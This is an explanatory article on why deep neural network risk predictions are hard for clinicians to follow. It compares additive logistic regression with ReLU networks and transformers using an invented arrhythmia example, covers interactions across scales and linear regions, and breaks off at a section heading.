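# Why clinicians cannot easily follow a deep neural network's predictions: non-linearity and interactions between inputs

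## What does a clinical prediction model do, and when can its reasoning be read?

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a person has a disease, or will suffer some event in the future, from several facts about that person, such as age, blood pressure, a laboratory result and whether they smoke. Each fact is entered as a number and is called an input, or a feature in the machine-learning literature. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) count more than 300 such models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19, and add that clinicians routinely use very few of them.

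Most older models are regression equations, in which each input has a weight that anyone can look up. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that developers increasingly use machine learning, including neural networks. A neural network also consists of weights, but it has many more of them, and a clinician can't learn what an input does by looking at any single one. This may be part of why hospital staff are wary. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, cite a survey in which 71 percent of intensive-care professionals either doubted that AI could be reliable in their decisions or were unsure.

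The PREVENT equations, which the American Heart Association developed in 2023, are a current example of the older kind. They estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from age, cholesterol, blood pressure, kidney function, diabetes, smoking and current treatment, with separate equations for women and men. In *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, Krishnan, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculated that a woman with otherwise average values crosses a risk of 7.5 percent at age 68, and a man at 63. With diabetes and stage 3 (moderate) kidney disease, the ages drop to 43 and 36. The 2025 US guideline on high blood pressure recommends medication at a risk of 7.5 percent or higher. US cholesterol guidance has also adopted a PREVENT equation, according to the commentary *The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline*.

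COMPOSER is a neural network that warns of sepsis in two emergency departments at UC San Diego. Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's disordered response to an infection, and early treatment helps. Every hour, COMPOSER uses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medications to produce a score for the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours. When the score passes a threshold, the nurse who opens the patient's chart sees an alert with the model's "top reasons." *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reported that 9.5 percent of sepsis patients died in hospital after the alarm went live, compared with the 11.4 percent expected from the earlier trend. The study compared periods before and after the launch without randomizing anyone, and only one of the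 two hospitals showed a significant fall, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement was due to the alarm.

Researchers judge the accuracy of such models mainly by how well they rank patients by risk and how well they are calibrated. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. *Perioperative risk scores* defines it as the probability that a randomly selected patient who had the event got a higher predicted risk than one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For outcomes such as survival, where the time of the event matters, the C-index measures ranking instead. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed outcomes. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20 percent have the event.

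A model can rank patients well by risk and still overestimate that risk or raise mostly false alarms. Riley and colleagues tested an eight-input model of death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. Its AUROC was a respectable 0.81, but it overestimated the risk for patients whose predicted risk was above 20 percent. COMPOSER has a higher AUROC in emergency departments, 0.938 to 0.945, but earlier testing found that only about one in five of its alarms was correct at the threshold the hospitals chose. These figures are averages over thousands of patients, so a nurse cannot use them to tell whether a particular alarm is correct. One way to find out is to look at how the model arrived at it.

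### A model small enough to read

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate the risk of a dangerous arrhythmia, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm, from two inputs. The first, x1, is low potassium, running from 0 (normal) to 1 (severely low). The second, x2, is the dose of digoxin, a drug for heart failure and irregular heartbeat, running from 0 (none) to 1 (full dose). Both belong in such a model. Potassium below 3.5 millimoles per liter promotes ventricular tachycardia, a fast and dangerous rhythm, even without the drug, as *Inhibition of KCa2 Channels Decreased the Risk of Ventricular Arrhythmia* describes, and the effective and toxic concentrations of digoxin overlap. The weights below are invented:

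log-odds = −3 + 1.5·x1 + 1.5·x2

This is a logistic regression, the standard equation for a yes-or-no outcome. It adds up the evidence as log-odds because a weighted sum can take any value, while a probability p has to stay between 0 and 1. The odds are p/(1−p), and their natural logarithm can also take any value. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)) converts the result back to a probability.

| Patient | Log-odds | Odds | Probability |
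|---|---|---|---|
| Normal potassium, no digoxin | −3 | 0.05 | 4.7% |
| Severely low potassium, no digoxin | −1.5 | 0.22 | 18.2% |
| Normal potassium, full dose | −1.5 | 0.22 | 18.2% |
| Severely low potassium, full dose | 0 | 1 | 50% |

The weight on potassium means the same thing for every patient. A drop from normal to severely low potassium adds 1.5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^1.5, or about 4.5. Medical papers routinely report such odds ratios. *Development and validation of an interpretable neural network* (Lee, Samad and colleagues, 2021) gives this ease of interpretation as one reason logistic regression remains popular in medicine.

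A clinician can also work out beforehand, without a computer, how a change will affect the estimate. For a patient on the full dose with severely low potassium, entering a normal potassium value lowers the log-odds by 1.5 and the estimate from 50 to 18.2 percent. Entering a half-corrected value, x1 = 0.5, gives log-odds of −0.75 and a probability of 32 percent.

Clinicians can also see when a weight looks wrong. If the weight on potassium were −1.5, the model would rate patients with low potassium as safer than the rest, and any cardiologist would object before seeing a prediction. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a similar case with real data, in which a model of death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used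 the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive.

The arrhythmia equation is an additive model, meaning its score is the sum of a separate contribution from each input. Each contribution is that input's main effect, the part that does not depend on anything else about the patient. The inputs do not interact in log-odds, but they do in probabilities. Severely low potassium adds 13.5 percentage points for a patient who takes no digoxin and 31.8 points for one on the full dose, although its weight is 1.5 in both cases. A claim that two inputs do or do not interact is therefore incomplete without the scale it applies to.

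For these two inputs, the additive form is probably wrong on the log-odds scale as well. Saad, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) write in *Digoxin Revisited* that low potassium makes the heart muscle more sensitive to digoxin and can cause poisoning at nominally safe drug levels. The two together should then add more than 3 to the log-odds, but the equation has no term for the excess. A statistician could add a term x1·x2 with its own weight, which a reader would see in the equation. A neural network can learn the same dependence without anyone specifying the term.

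Lee and colleagues point out that a single weight can only make predicted risk rise or fall as blood pressure increases, although both low and high pressure are a concern during surgery. The usual remedy is to divide blood pressure into ranges and give each range its own weight, which replaces the straight line with a curve that dips in the middle. The model is then non-linear but still additive. The curve is the same for every patient, so a clinician can look at it and judge whether it makes sense. Non-linearity in one input at a time is therefore not much of an obstacle. The model becomes harder to follow when the curve for one input changes shape with the values of the others.

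A readable weight also does not show how an input affects patients. In Lipton's example, the weight for flu vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weakened immunity. Weights can also be hard to understand together, even when all of them are visible. The basic PREVENT equations have 19 coefficients, including some for interactions that let the effect of a risk factor vary with age. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting estimates may not be intuitive for clinicians or patients, so they tabulated the results for a range of hypothetical people.

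### Layers of weighted sums

A neural network starts from the same arithmetic. Its basic part, a unit, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function called an activation function. A common one leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. A layer is a set of units that receive the same inputs but have different weights. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, up to a final unit. In a risk model, this final unit typically forms a weighted sum and converts it to a probability, as logistic regression does, so a network with only this unit is a logistic regression.

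The middle layers are called hidden layers, and a network with several of them is called "deep," though there is no agreed minimum. Without the activation functions, the hidden layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The network would reduce to one equation with one weight per input, which a clinician could read as before.

With the activation functions in place, the weights in the final unit apply to the outputs of hidden units rather than directly to inputs such as potassium or digoxin. Each hidden unit combines many inputs in a way that helped the model fit its training data, and these combinations have no assigned names.

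COMPOSER, a small network described in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021), illustrates this in practice. It uses 108 features derived from 40 clinical variables, including potassium, partly by adding the recent history of each measurement. The data pass through a layer of 40 units and then one of 25 before the final score. Before the first layer, the network also scales each measurement down according to its age, at a rate that it learns separately for each variable. At the rate with which training begins, a day-old potassium result enters the first layer at about 54 percent of its original distance from the average, so it no longer matches the number on the laboratory report.

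### Three things that "understanding a model" can mean

Whether a clinician can understand such a network depends on what "understand" means, and people who disagree about "black boxes" often mean different things by it. Lipton's paper is still the usual starting point for distinguishing these meanings.

In one sense, a model's reasoning can be read if a person, given the inputs and the weights, could work through every calculation by hand in reasonable time to get its output. Lipton calls this simulatability. A person could do this easily for the arrhythmia equation and, with patience and a calculator, for PREVENT, but not for COMPOSER during a shift.

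A person may also understand a model by knowing what each part of it does, which Lipton calls decomposability. In a decomposable model, every input, weight and intermediate step has a meaning that can be put into words, such as "extra log-odds for severely low potassium." Such a model can still be too big to work through by hand. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which sorts current models by Lipton's terms, counts computationally complex models as decomposable if they represent each input's effect as its own curve, or in an explicit interaction term, that a reader can plot and study separately. A hidden unit that mixes dozens of inputs does not meet this condition.

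In the last and much weakest meaning, the clinician has a summary of one prediction, which some method produces after the fact and which need not show how the model works. The "top reasons" in a COMPOSER alert are an example. Lipton does not dismiss such summaries, and observes that people's explanations of their own decisions are no better, since people may decide by one process and explain by another. But a plausible summary can still mislead. A nurse who reads that lactate and heart rate were the top reasons for an alert still cannot calculate the score or tell what it would have been with a normal lactate.

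A regression with thousands of inputs is too large for anyone to work through, and a compact network may be easier to follow than a sprawling decision tree. As Lipton argues, it is therefore too simple to say that regression offers all three kinds of understanding and deep networks only the last. The arrhythmia equation is readable because it is short, its parts have clinical names and, above all, each weight does the same thing in every patient.

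People disagree about how much it matters if a model lacks these properties, and Abgrall and colleagues set out both sides. Clinicians prescribe paracetamol and order MRI scans without fully understanding how either works, so a model that consistently outperforms them might be worth using on its record alone, provided that they have some independent way of confirming its decisions. On the other side, it is unclear how anyone can take responsibility for a decision based on a model they do not understand. A model can also predict well for bad reasons. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model of death in intensive care in which a visit from a priest was a strong predictor. This association no doubt held in the hospital that supplied the data, but it would be misleading wherever priests visit on a different pattern.

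In an additive model, a clinician can spot a suspect input, such as a priest's visit, by reading the list of weights. In a deep network, the same input may raise the predicted risk for one patient, lower it for another and have no effect for a third, depending on the rest of the record. No single weight has a fixed meaning, so the clinician can't find a suspect input and remove it this way. The question is whether another check can replace this one.

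## How do non-linear units make one input's effect depend on the others?

A neural network with three hidden units can represent the extra danger of low potassium in a patient who takes digoxin, which the arrhythmia regression left out.

### Without activation functions, the layers collapse

Suppose the arrhythmia model gets a hidden layer between its two inputs, low potassium (x1) and digoxin dose (x2), and its final sum. For the moment, the hidden units have no activation function. One passes on x1, another passes on x2, and a third computes x1 + x2 − 1. The final unit combines them, again with invented weights:

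log-odds = −3 + 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 2·(x1 + x2 − 1)

Multiplying this out gives an ordinary regression:

log-odds = −5 + 2.5·x1 + 2.5·x2

The hidden layer has disappeared, and the same thing happens in a network of any size. Let W1 be the table of weights (the matrix) in the first layer and b1 its constants, and let W2 and b2 be those of the next layer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the general identity:

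W2(W1x + b1) + b2 = (W2W1)x + (W2b1 + b2)

The product W2W1 is a fixed set of weights, here 2.5 and 2.5, so the two linear layers are equivalent to one. Repeating this step reduces any number of linear layers to one. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) checks the identity numerically by passing random data through two linear layers and through the single combined layer. The results agree to within 1.78 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error.

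### One unit that switches on

Now give each hidden unit the activation function that turns negative sums into zero, max(0, x), known as ReLU (rectified linear unit).

h1 = ReLU(x1)

h2 = ReLU(x2)

h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

log-odds = −3 + 0.5·h1 + 0.5·h2 + 2·h3

Since x1 and x2 are never negative, ReLU doesn't change h1 or h2. It changes only h3, which now stays at zero until x1 and x2 add up to more than 1.

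| Patient | h1 | h2 | h3 | Log-odds | Probability | Probability in the additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal potassium, no digoxin | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Severely low potassium, no digoxin | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | 7.6% | 18.2% |
| Normal potassium, full dose | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2.5 | 7.6% | 18.2% |
| Severely low potassium, full dose | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The network and the additive model give the same prediction for a patient with neither risk factor and for a patient with both, but different predictions for patients with only one.

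For a patient who takes no digoxin, the sum inside h3 starts at −1 and rises only to 0 as potassium falls, so h3 never switches on. Potassium affects the score only through h1, and the whole fall adds 0.5 to the log-odds. For a patient on the full dose, the sum starts at 0, and any fall in potassium pushes it above zero. Potassium then affects the score through both h1, with a weight of 0.5, and h3, with a weight of 2. The same fall adds 2.5 to the log-odds and raises the risk from 7.6 to 50 percent.

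On half the dose, h3 switches on halfway through the fall in potassium. The first half of the fall adds 0.25 to the log-odds and raises the risk from 6.0 to 7.6 percent. The second half adds 1.25 and raises the risk to 22.3 percent. Digoxin changes the point at which falling potassium starts to have a larger effect, even though the network never multiplies digoxin by potassium.

One input can change another's effect only if both feed into the same non-linear unit. The survey *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) describes a method that uses this fact to detect interactions, by tracing strong weights from the inputs to the hidden units they share. But sharing a unit doesn't prove that two inputs interact. A unit that computes ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) is on for every possible patient in this example, so it only adds a linear function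 of the two inputs. Interactions from several units can also cancel each other out.

### What counts as an interaction

A standard measure of interaction compares the four patients in the table. If f(x1, x2) is the model's score, the measure is the double difference:

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

In the network, the double difference is 0 + 2.5 + 2.5 − 3 = 2. This equals the effect of potassium with digoxin (2.5) minus its effect without digoxin (0.5), and starting from digoxin's effect instead gives the same number. In an additive model, the double difference is always zero. Epidemiologists apply the formula to risks, as VanderWeele and Knol (2014) do in *A Tutorial on Interaction*. Researchers also use it in trials that give patients one of two treatments, both or neither, which *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* discusses.

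*Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) gives a definition for continuous inputs that Tsang and colleagues still use. Two inputs interact if the effect of changing one on the score depends on the value of the other. For smooth functions, this means that the mixed second derivative, ∂²f/∂x1∂x2, is nonzero somewhere. If there is no interaction, the score is the sum of two functions, one that leaves out x1 and one that leaves out x2. The definition covers far more than products such as x1·x2. Tsang and colleagues point out that it also covers sin(x1 + x2), which can't be written as a function of x1 plus a function of x2.

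The derivative test fails for ReLU networks. While h3 is off, the arrhythmia network's score is exactly −3 + 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2. While h3 is on, it is −5 + 2.5·x1 + 2.5·x2, the same equation the network reduced to without activation functions. Each equation covers a linear region, a set of patients for whom the same units are on and the score follows one linear equation. Inside either region, the slope for potassium is constant, so its derivative with respect to digoxin is zero. The interaction occurs only at the border between the regions, x1 + x2 = 1, where the slope jumps from 0.5 to 2.5 and so has no derivative.

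A method that uses second derivatives at individual patients to detect interactions will therefore find none in any ReLU network, as Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) warn in *Explaining Explanations*. They replace ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus, (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βx)), a smooth curve that approaches ReLU as β grows. In the arrhythmia network with β = 10, the mixed derivative is 5 on the border and below 0.001 for a patient with normal potassium and no digoxin. Adding up the mixed derivative over all combinations of potassium and dose gives a double difference of 1.72. With β = 100, the result is 1.97, close to the true value of 2.

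Interactions can involve more than two inputs. Saad and colleagues note that low magnesium and high calcium also make the heart more sensitive to digoxin. If x3 stands for low magnesium, a unit ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2) stays at zero unless all three inputs are fairly high. The degree to which digoxin increases potassium's effect then depends on magnesium. To describe potassium's effect, a clinician would have to specify both the digoxin and magnesium values.

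Non-linearity alone does not cause this difficulty. The function x1² + x2 is non-linear, because raising x1 from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.25 while raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.75. But those amounts are the same whatever x2 is, so the double difference is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. A network whose hidden units each received a single input would also be additive, like the regression with a curve for blood pressure.

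Friedman and Popescu tested non-linearity and interactions separately on artificial data with 100 inputs, of which only eight mattered. The true formula contained a three-way interaction, a two-way interaction, a strongly curved effect of one input and straight-line effects of two others. A model limited to straight lines had an error of 0.58 in estimating the formula. Allowing curves reduced the error to 0.43, and allowing interactions reduced it to 0.18. Because they built strong interactions into the data, the same gain cannot be assumed for patient data.

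They also warn that a model may contain interactions that don't exist in the process it predicts. Finding an interaction in a network is therefore weak evidence of one in the body. A false interaction can arise when two inputs are highly correlated, such as blood creatinine and urea, which both rise when the kidneys fail. If x1 and x2 are nearly equal in most patients, x1² and x1·x2 are nearly equal as well, and a network may learn x1·x2 when the true relationship is x1². The predictions will be similar for most patients, but for one with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.2, x1² gives 1 and x1·x2 gives 0.2.

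### An interaction on one scale may be absent on another

The double difference of 2 is in log-odds. The additive regression's double difference is zero in log-odds but 18.3 percentage points in probability (31.8 with digoxin minus 13.5 without).

In an example from *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024), a factor that multiplies the odds by five raises a person's risk from 20 to 55.6 percent. The same factor raises a risk of 2 percent only to 9.3 percent. This difference comes from the S-shaped curve that converts log-odds to probabilities, not from the weights. The curve is steepest at 50 percent and flattens toward 0 and 100.

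*Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on models of social networks, calls this kind of interaction "mechanical" and distinguishes it from a "conceptual" interaction, which is part of the model's score. The arrhythmia network has both. Low potassium raises the risk by 2.8 points without digoxin and 42.4 points with it, a double difference of 39.6 points. Deleting h3 makes the score additive and lowers the risk for the patient with both factors to 11.9 percent. The double difference shrinks to 1.5 points, so almost all of the interaction in probabilities depends on h3.

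The choice of scale can reverse the sign of an interaction. VanderWeele and Knol use data in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11 percent for people with neither exposure, 0.67 percent for those exposed only to asbestos, 0.95 percent for those who only smoked and 4.5 percent for those with both. The double difference in probabilities is 3.0 percentage points, so the two exposures together add more risk than the sum of their separate effects. But the two together multiply the odds by 42.8, which is less than 53.4, the product of the separate odds ratios, so the double difference in log-odds is about −0.22.

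VanderWeele and Knol add that if two exposures both affect an outcome, they must interact on some scale, so reporting only that an interaction exists is not very informative. The choice of scale depends on the purpose, and they argue for using probabilities when deciding whom to help first. If the effects are causal, removing asbestos would prevent about 36 cancers per 1,000 smokers and about 6 per 1,000 non-smokers, even though asbestos multiplies the risk by more in non-smokers.

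They give a similar warning about factor V Leiden, an inherited mutation that promotes blood clots. Oral contraceptives multiply the risk of a clot by about the same factor with or without the mutation. The mutation still matters when deciding whether to take them, because carriers start from a risk about seven times as high, so the same multiplication adds far more clots. For reading a model, log-odds is the more useful scale because the model adds up its evidence there. If an input interacts with others in log-odds, no single weight can describe its effect, but one weight is still enough if the interaction appears only when log-odds are converted to probabilities.

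### The slope at one patient

Every ReLU network has an exact formula for how its score responds to small changes in one patient's inputs. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) derive it in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*. They record which hidden units are on for that patient in matrices D1, D2 and so on, one per hidden layer, which have a 1 on the diagonal for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. For a network with two hidden layers, the slopes of the log-odds are:

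slopes = W3·D2·W2·D1·W1

Each D deletes the units that are off, leaving the product of weight matrices from the network without activation functions. A ReLU network therefore reduces to a regression, but the regression differs between patients.

The arrhythmia network has one hidden layer, so its slopes are W2·D1·W1. For a patient with x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.4, the inputs add up to 0.8, h3 is off, and both slopes are 0.5. For a patient with 0.7 and 0.7, the sum is 1.4, h3 is on, and both slopes are 2.5. One can also calculate an input's slope by multiplying the weights along each route from that input to the output, then adding the products for the routes that pass only through units that are on. For potassium, the product is 0.5 for the route through h1 and 2 for the route through h3, but the second route counts only for patients whose inputs turn h3 on.

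The regression for one patient holds exactly for everyone in the same linear region. Sudjianto and colleagues show that each region is defined by linear conditions on the inputs, such as x1 + x2 > 1, but even their illustrative network with two inputs and six hidden units has 22 regions. In some regions every unit in a layer is off, so the slopes are all zero and small changes in the inputs do not affect the prediction. The regressions are related because they all come from the same weights. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) describes each one as the original network with some rows removed.

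A slope is reliable only as far as the border. Suppose someone enters a normal potassium value for the patient with 0.7 and 0.7. With a slope of 2.5, the log-odds should fall by 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75, which would lower the risk from 18.2 to 3.7 percent. The network actually predicts 6.6 percent, because h3 switches off when x1 falls below 0.3, and the log-odds then fall by only 0.5 per unit for the rest of the correction. A clinician who knew the exact slopes for this patient would still be wrong about what the model predicts after treatment, unless they also knew where the border was.

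### Two inputs that mean nothing alone

In the arrhythmia network, low potassium always raises the risk, but by varying amounts. In the function XOR ("exclusive or"), even the direction of one input's effect depends on the other input. XOR equals 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Transfusions of red blood cells between people with blood groups A and B follow this pattern, because the blood is incompatible when the donor's group differs from the recipient's. Neither person's group alone indicates whether the transfusion is dangerous.

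No additive model can represent XOR. In an additive model, f(1,0) + f(0,1) must equal f(0,0) + f(1,1), but for XOR the left side is 2 and the right side is 0. If all four combinations are equally common, the additive model with the smallest squared error predicts 0.5 for everyone. It gives both inputs a weight of zero, so a reader would conclude that neither matters.

Two ReLU units are enough to solve the problem:

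f = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

The first unit counts how many inputs are 1. The second switches on only when both inputs are 1, and its weight of −2 brings the result back to zero. Raising x1 from 0 to 1 therefore adds 1 when x2 is 0 and subtracts 1 when x2 is 1. Sattelberg and colleagues also use XOR as an example because it is small enough to analyze completely. Their version has two ReLU units with the same input weights and different constants.

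The first layer of this network has only positive weights, although each input lowers the output in half of the cases. In medicine, VanderWeele and Knol call such a reversal a qualitative or "crossover" interaction. It matters most when a treatment helps some patients and harms others, because an average effect near zero may hide both the benefit and the harm.

### Multiplication in transformers

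Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, have another source of interactions. They process a sequence of items, such as the words in a clinical note, and represent each item as a list of numbers. An operation called attention updates each item with a weighted average over the items in the sequence. An ordinary layer's weights stay fixed after training, but *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that the network computes attention weights from the input data. Attention therefore multiplies two quantities that both depend on the patient's data.

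Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attention weight on the potassium result is 0.1 for a patient not taking digoxin and 0.8 for a patient on the full dose. The same potassium value then contributes eight times as much to the average for the second patient, without any unit having to switch on or off.

Multiplying two weighted sums produces interactions between all the inputs they contain. For example, (x1 + 2·x2)·(3·x1 + x2) equals 3·x1² + 7·x1·x2 + 2·x2². *Infinite-Dimensional Feature Interaction* (2024) gives the general expansion, which contains every pairwise product of the inputs. The mixed derivative here is 7 everywhere, so the slope for x1 changes whenever x2 does. In a ReLU network, the slope stays constant until the inputs cross a border between linear regions.

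Attention computes its weights from scores, each of which multiplies a weighted sum of one item's numbers by a weighted sum of another's. A further function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. In *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, O'Desky (2026) isolates the part of a score that depends on both items by subtracting the parts that remain when one or both are set to zero: P(u,v) − P(u,0) − P(0,v) + P(0,0). This is the double difference again, applied to items instead of single inputs. O'Desky also notes that the rest of a transformer layer processes each item separately. If potassium and digoxin are separate items in a record, they can interact only after attention has combined their information.

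According to *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025), one layer of attention relates items in pairs, a second adds interactions among three, and further layers eventually involve the whole sequence. The weight the network gives a potassium result may then depend on digoxin, kidney function and a remark in the admission note.

We can still write an equation for a single input. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) fixed the input-dependent parts of several open language models, including the attention weights, at their values for one text. This turned each model into a sum with one matrix for each item in the text. The sum reproduced the original output to about one part in a million at the higher numerical precision tested.

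These matrices cannot be read as slopes, because changing a word would also change the weights that Golden had frozen. Each matrix depends on the entire text, so the equation does not hold for even a slightly different input. A transformer therefore needs a new equation for every record, whereas in a ReLU network one regression applies to all patients in the same linear region.

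## Why can a person not trace a full-size network?

A reader can draw the arrhythmia network on paper as a square whose sides are its two inputs, low potassium and digoxin dose. A diagonal border divides the square, and a different linear equation applies on each side. To trace a prediction, the reader finds which side the patient is on and uses that side's equation. The same procedure works for any ReLU network, but a full-size one has so many borders that two similar patients may need different equations. A computer can find the right equation for each patient, but the reader still has to understand why the weights differ between patients, and people struggle to follow more than about four variables acting together.

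### How many linear regions a network has

Patients in the same linear region have the same activation pattern, which is the list of which hidden units are on and which are off. A network with n hidden units has at most 2^n patterns, so each extra unit doubles the maximum. Three units allow up to 8 patterns. The sepsis model COMPOSER has 65 hidden units, and a ReLU network with that many could have up to 2^65 patterns, or about 37 billion billion.

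Many of these patterns never occur. In the arrhythmia network, h1 and h2 are on for every patient who has somewhat low potassium and takes some digoxin. Only h3 varies among these patients, so they produce only two patterns. In the XOR network, the second unit is on only when x1 + x2 exceeds 1, and the first unit is always on in that case. Sattelberg and colleagues find an impossible pattern of this kind in their own XOR network, and give such cases as part of the reason the number of regions doesn't simply double with every unit.

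Geometry limits the number further. With two inputs, each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line, and three lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces rather than eight. For N units in a single layer and d inputs, the maximum number of pieces is

C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,d)

where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of N. Forty units and two inputs give 1 + 40 + 780 = 821 regions, although 2^40 is about a trillion.

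Deeper networks can have many more regions, because the borders of units in later layers bend wherever they cross the border of an earlier unit. But few networks come anywhere near the maximum. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove a much lower limit for the average network with random weights, which is how training begins. In any sufficiently large cube of possible inputs, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most

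(T·N)^d / d!

provided that the number of hidden units, N, is at least as large as the number of inputs, d. The constant T depends on how steeply the units respond to the inputs and on how their constants are distributed. The number of layers does not appear in the formula. To create many more regions, a typical unit would have to switch on and off repeatedly as the inputs change, which takes either very large weights or closely coordinated ones.

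The proof does not rule out that training could produce such weights, so Hanin and Rolnick counted regions while networks learned to recognize handwritten digits. They used two-dimensional slices through the space of inputs, where they expected about N²/2 regions for a network of N units, or 1,800 for three layers of 20 units. The counts started near the expected values, fell slightly, recovered and never grew exponentially. The counts also stayed close to their starting values in networks that had to memorize random data, even though extra regions would have helped.

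This limit is manageable for a model with two inputs, but it grows quickly with more inputs because the number of inputs is the exponent in the formula. For 160 hidden units and 35 inputs, with T set to 1, the formula gives about 10^37 regions. That is a tiny fraction of the 10^48 conceivable patterns, but still far more than anyone could list. When a network has more inputs than hidden units, as COMPOSER does with its 108 features, the limit goes back to 2^N, which is the number of all conceivable patterns.

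Most of these regions will never contain a patient, because some correspond to impossible combinations of measurements and a million patients can occupy at most a million regions. So the total number of regions matters less to a clinician than how often similar patients share an equation.

Training may reduce the number of regions around real data. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, measure how densely borders are packed around the data points, averaged over small random shifts in the units' constants. They replicated earlier experiments in which the number of regions near the training data dropped sharply late in training. As it dropped, the networks became more resistant to tiny input changes chosen to cause errors. They also show mathematically that borders are less dense in networks whose hidden layers reduce the data to a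 few dimensions. A count made midway through training may therefore be too high for the finished model.

### The exact equation for one patient

A computer can extract the equation for one patient very quickly. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) describes a method called OpenBox, which applies the slope formula from the previous section to the patient's data and adds the constants. The resulting equation gives exactly the same score as the network.

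OpenBox also finds the conditions that define the patient's linear region, one for each hidden unit, and removes any that the others already guarantee. The remaining conditions can still take more work to read than the equation. In a ReLU network with 108 inputs and 65 hidden units, the equation has 108 weights, while the conditions can have about 7,000 in total (108 for each of up to 65 conditions). A clinician who skips the conditions doesn't know how much the patient's inputs can change before the equation stops being valid.

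Two patients on either side of a border can have nearly the same risk but very different equations. Suppose two patients in the arrhythmia example both take half the full dose of digoxin and have potassium inputs of 0.45 and 0.55. The network gives them risks of 7.4 and 8.5 percent. But the weight on potassium is 0.5 for the first patient and 2.5 for the second, because h3 is on only for the second. The first patient's equation would therefore be misleading for the second.

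Sudjianto and colleagues measured how often real cases share an equation. They trained ReLU networks on four non-medical datasets and counted the equations that the training cases needed.

| Data | Inputs | Hidden units | Training cases | Equations | Cases per equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial wave | 1 | 160 | 1,600 | 64 | 25 |
| Artificial circles | 2 | 160 | 1,600 | 530 | 3.0 |
| Boston house prices | 13 | 40 | about 400 | 155 | 2.6 |
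| Credit risk | 35 | 160 | about 7,900 | 7,423 | 1.1 |

In the credit data, almost every person had a separate equation. Of the regions, 98.2 percent contained either a single case or only cases with the same outcome. Sudjianto and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the network has adapted to chance patterns in its training data, and they doubt that the equations for such small regions are reliable. Yet the network still ranked new cases fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.80.

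Networks with few regions can have the same problem. Chu and colleagues trained networks with only ten hidden units to tell ankle boots from bags and coats from pullovers in small photographs. The training images produced 78 and 23 patterns, out of a possible 1,024. But only about half of the test images had weights that matched those of their nearest neighbors. With such a network, a clinician who had worked out the equation for one patient could not assume that it applied to the most similar patient.

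Results for patient records may differ from those for photographs and credit files. Many clinical inputs are yes-or-no facts and others are correlated, so patients may fall into fewer regions. But hospital models often have more than 35 inputs, which may have the opposite effect. The proportion of patients who share an equation therefore has to be measured for each model, which is easy with either method.

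The number of equations also exaggerates the difficulty if many are nearly the same. Sattelberg and colleagues grouped the regions of networks trained on handwritten digits and preserved much of the accuracy with fewer equations. Sudjianto and colleagues merged small regions into larger neighbors with similar weights, which sometimes even improved predictions. Chu and colleagues instead trained networks with weights that could not be negative and should mostly be zero. For telling boots from bags, this reduced the number of patterns from 78 to 3 while accuracy stayed at 99.9 percent, but for telling coats from pullovers, the number fell only from 23 to 18.

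These results suggest that some networks are more complicated than they need to be. A simplified network helps a clinician only if the hospital uses it in place of the original, because otherwise the clinician is reading a model that did not make the prediction.

### Counting the possible interactions

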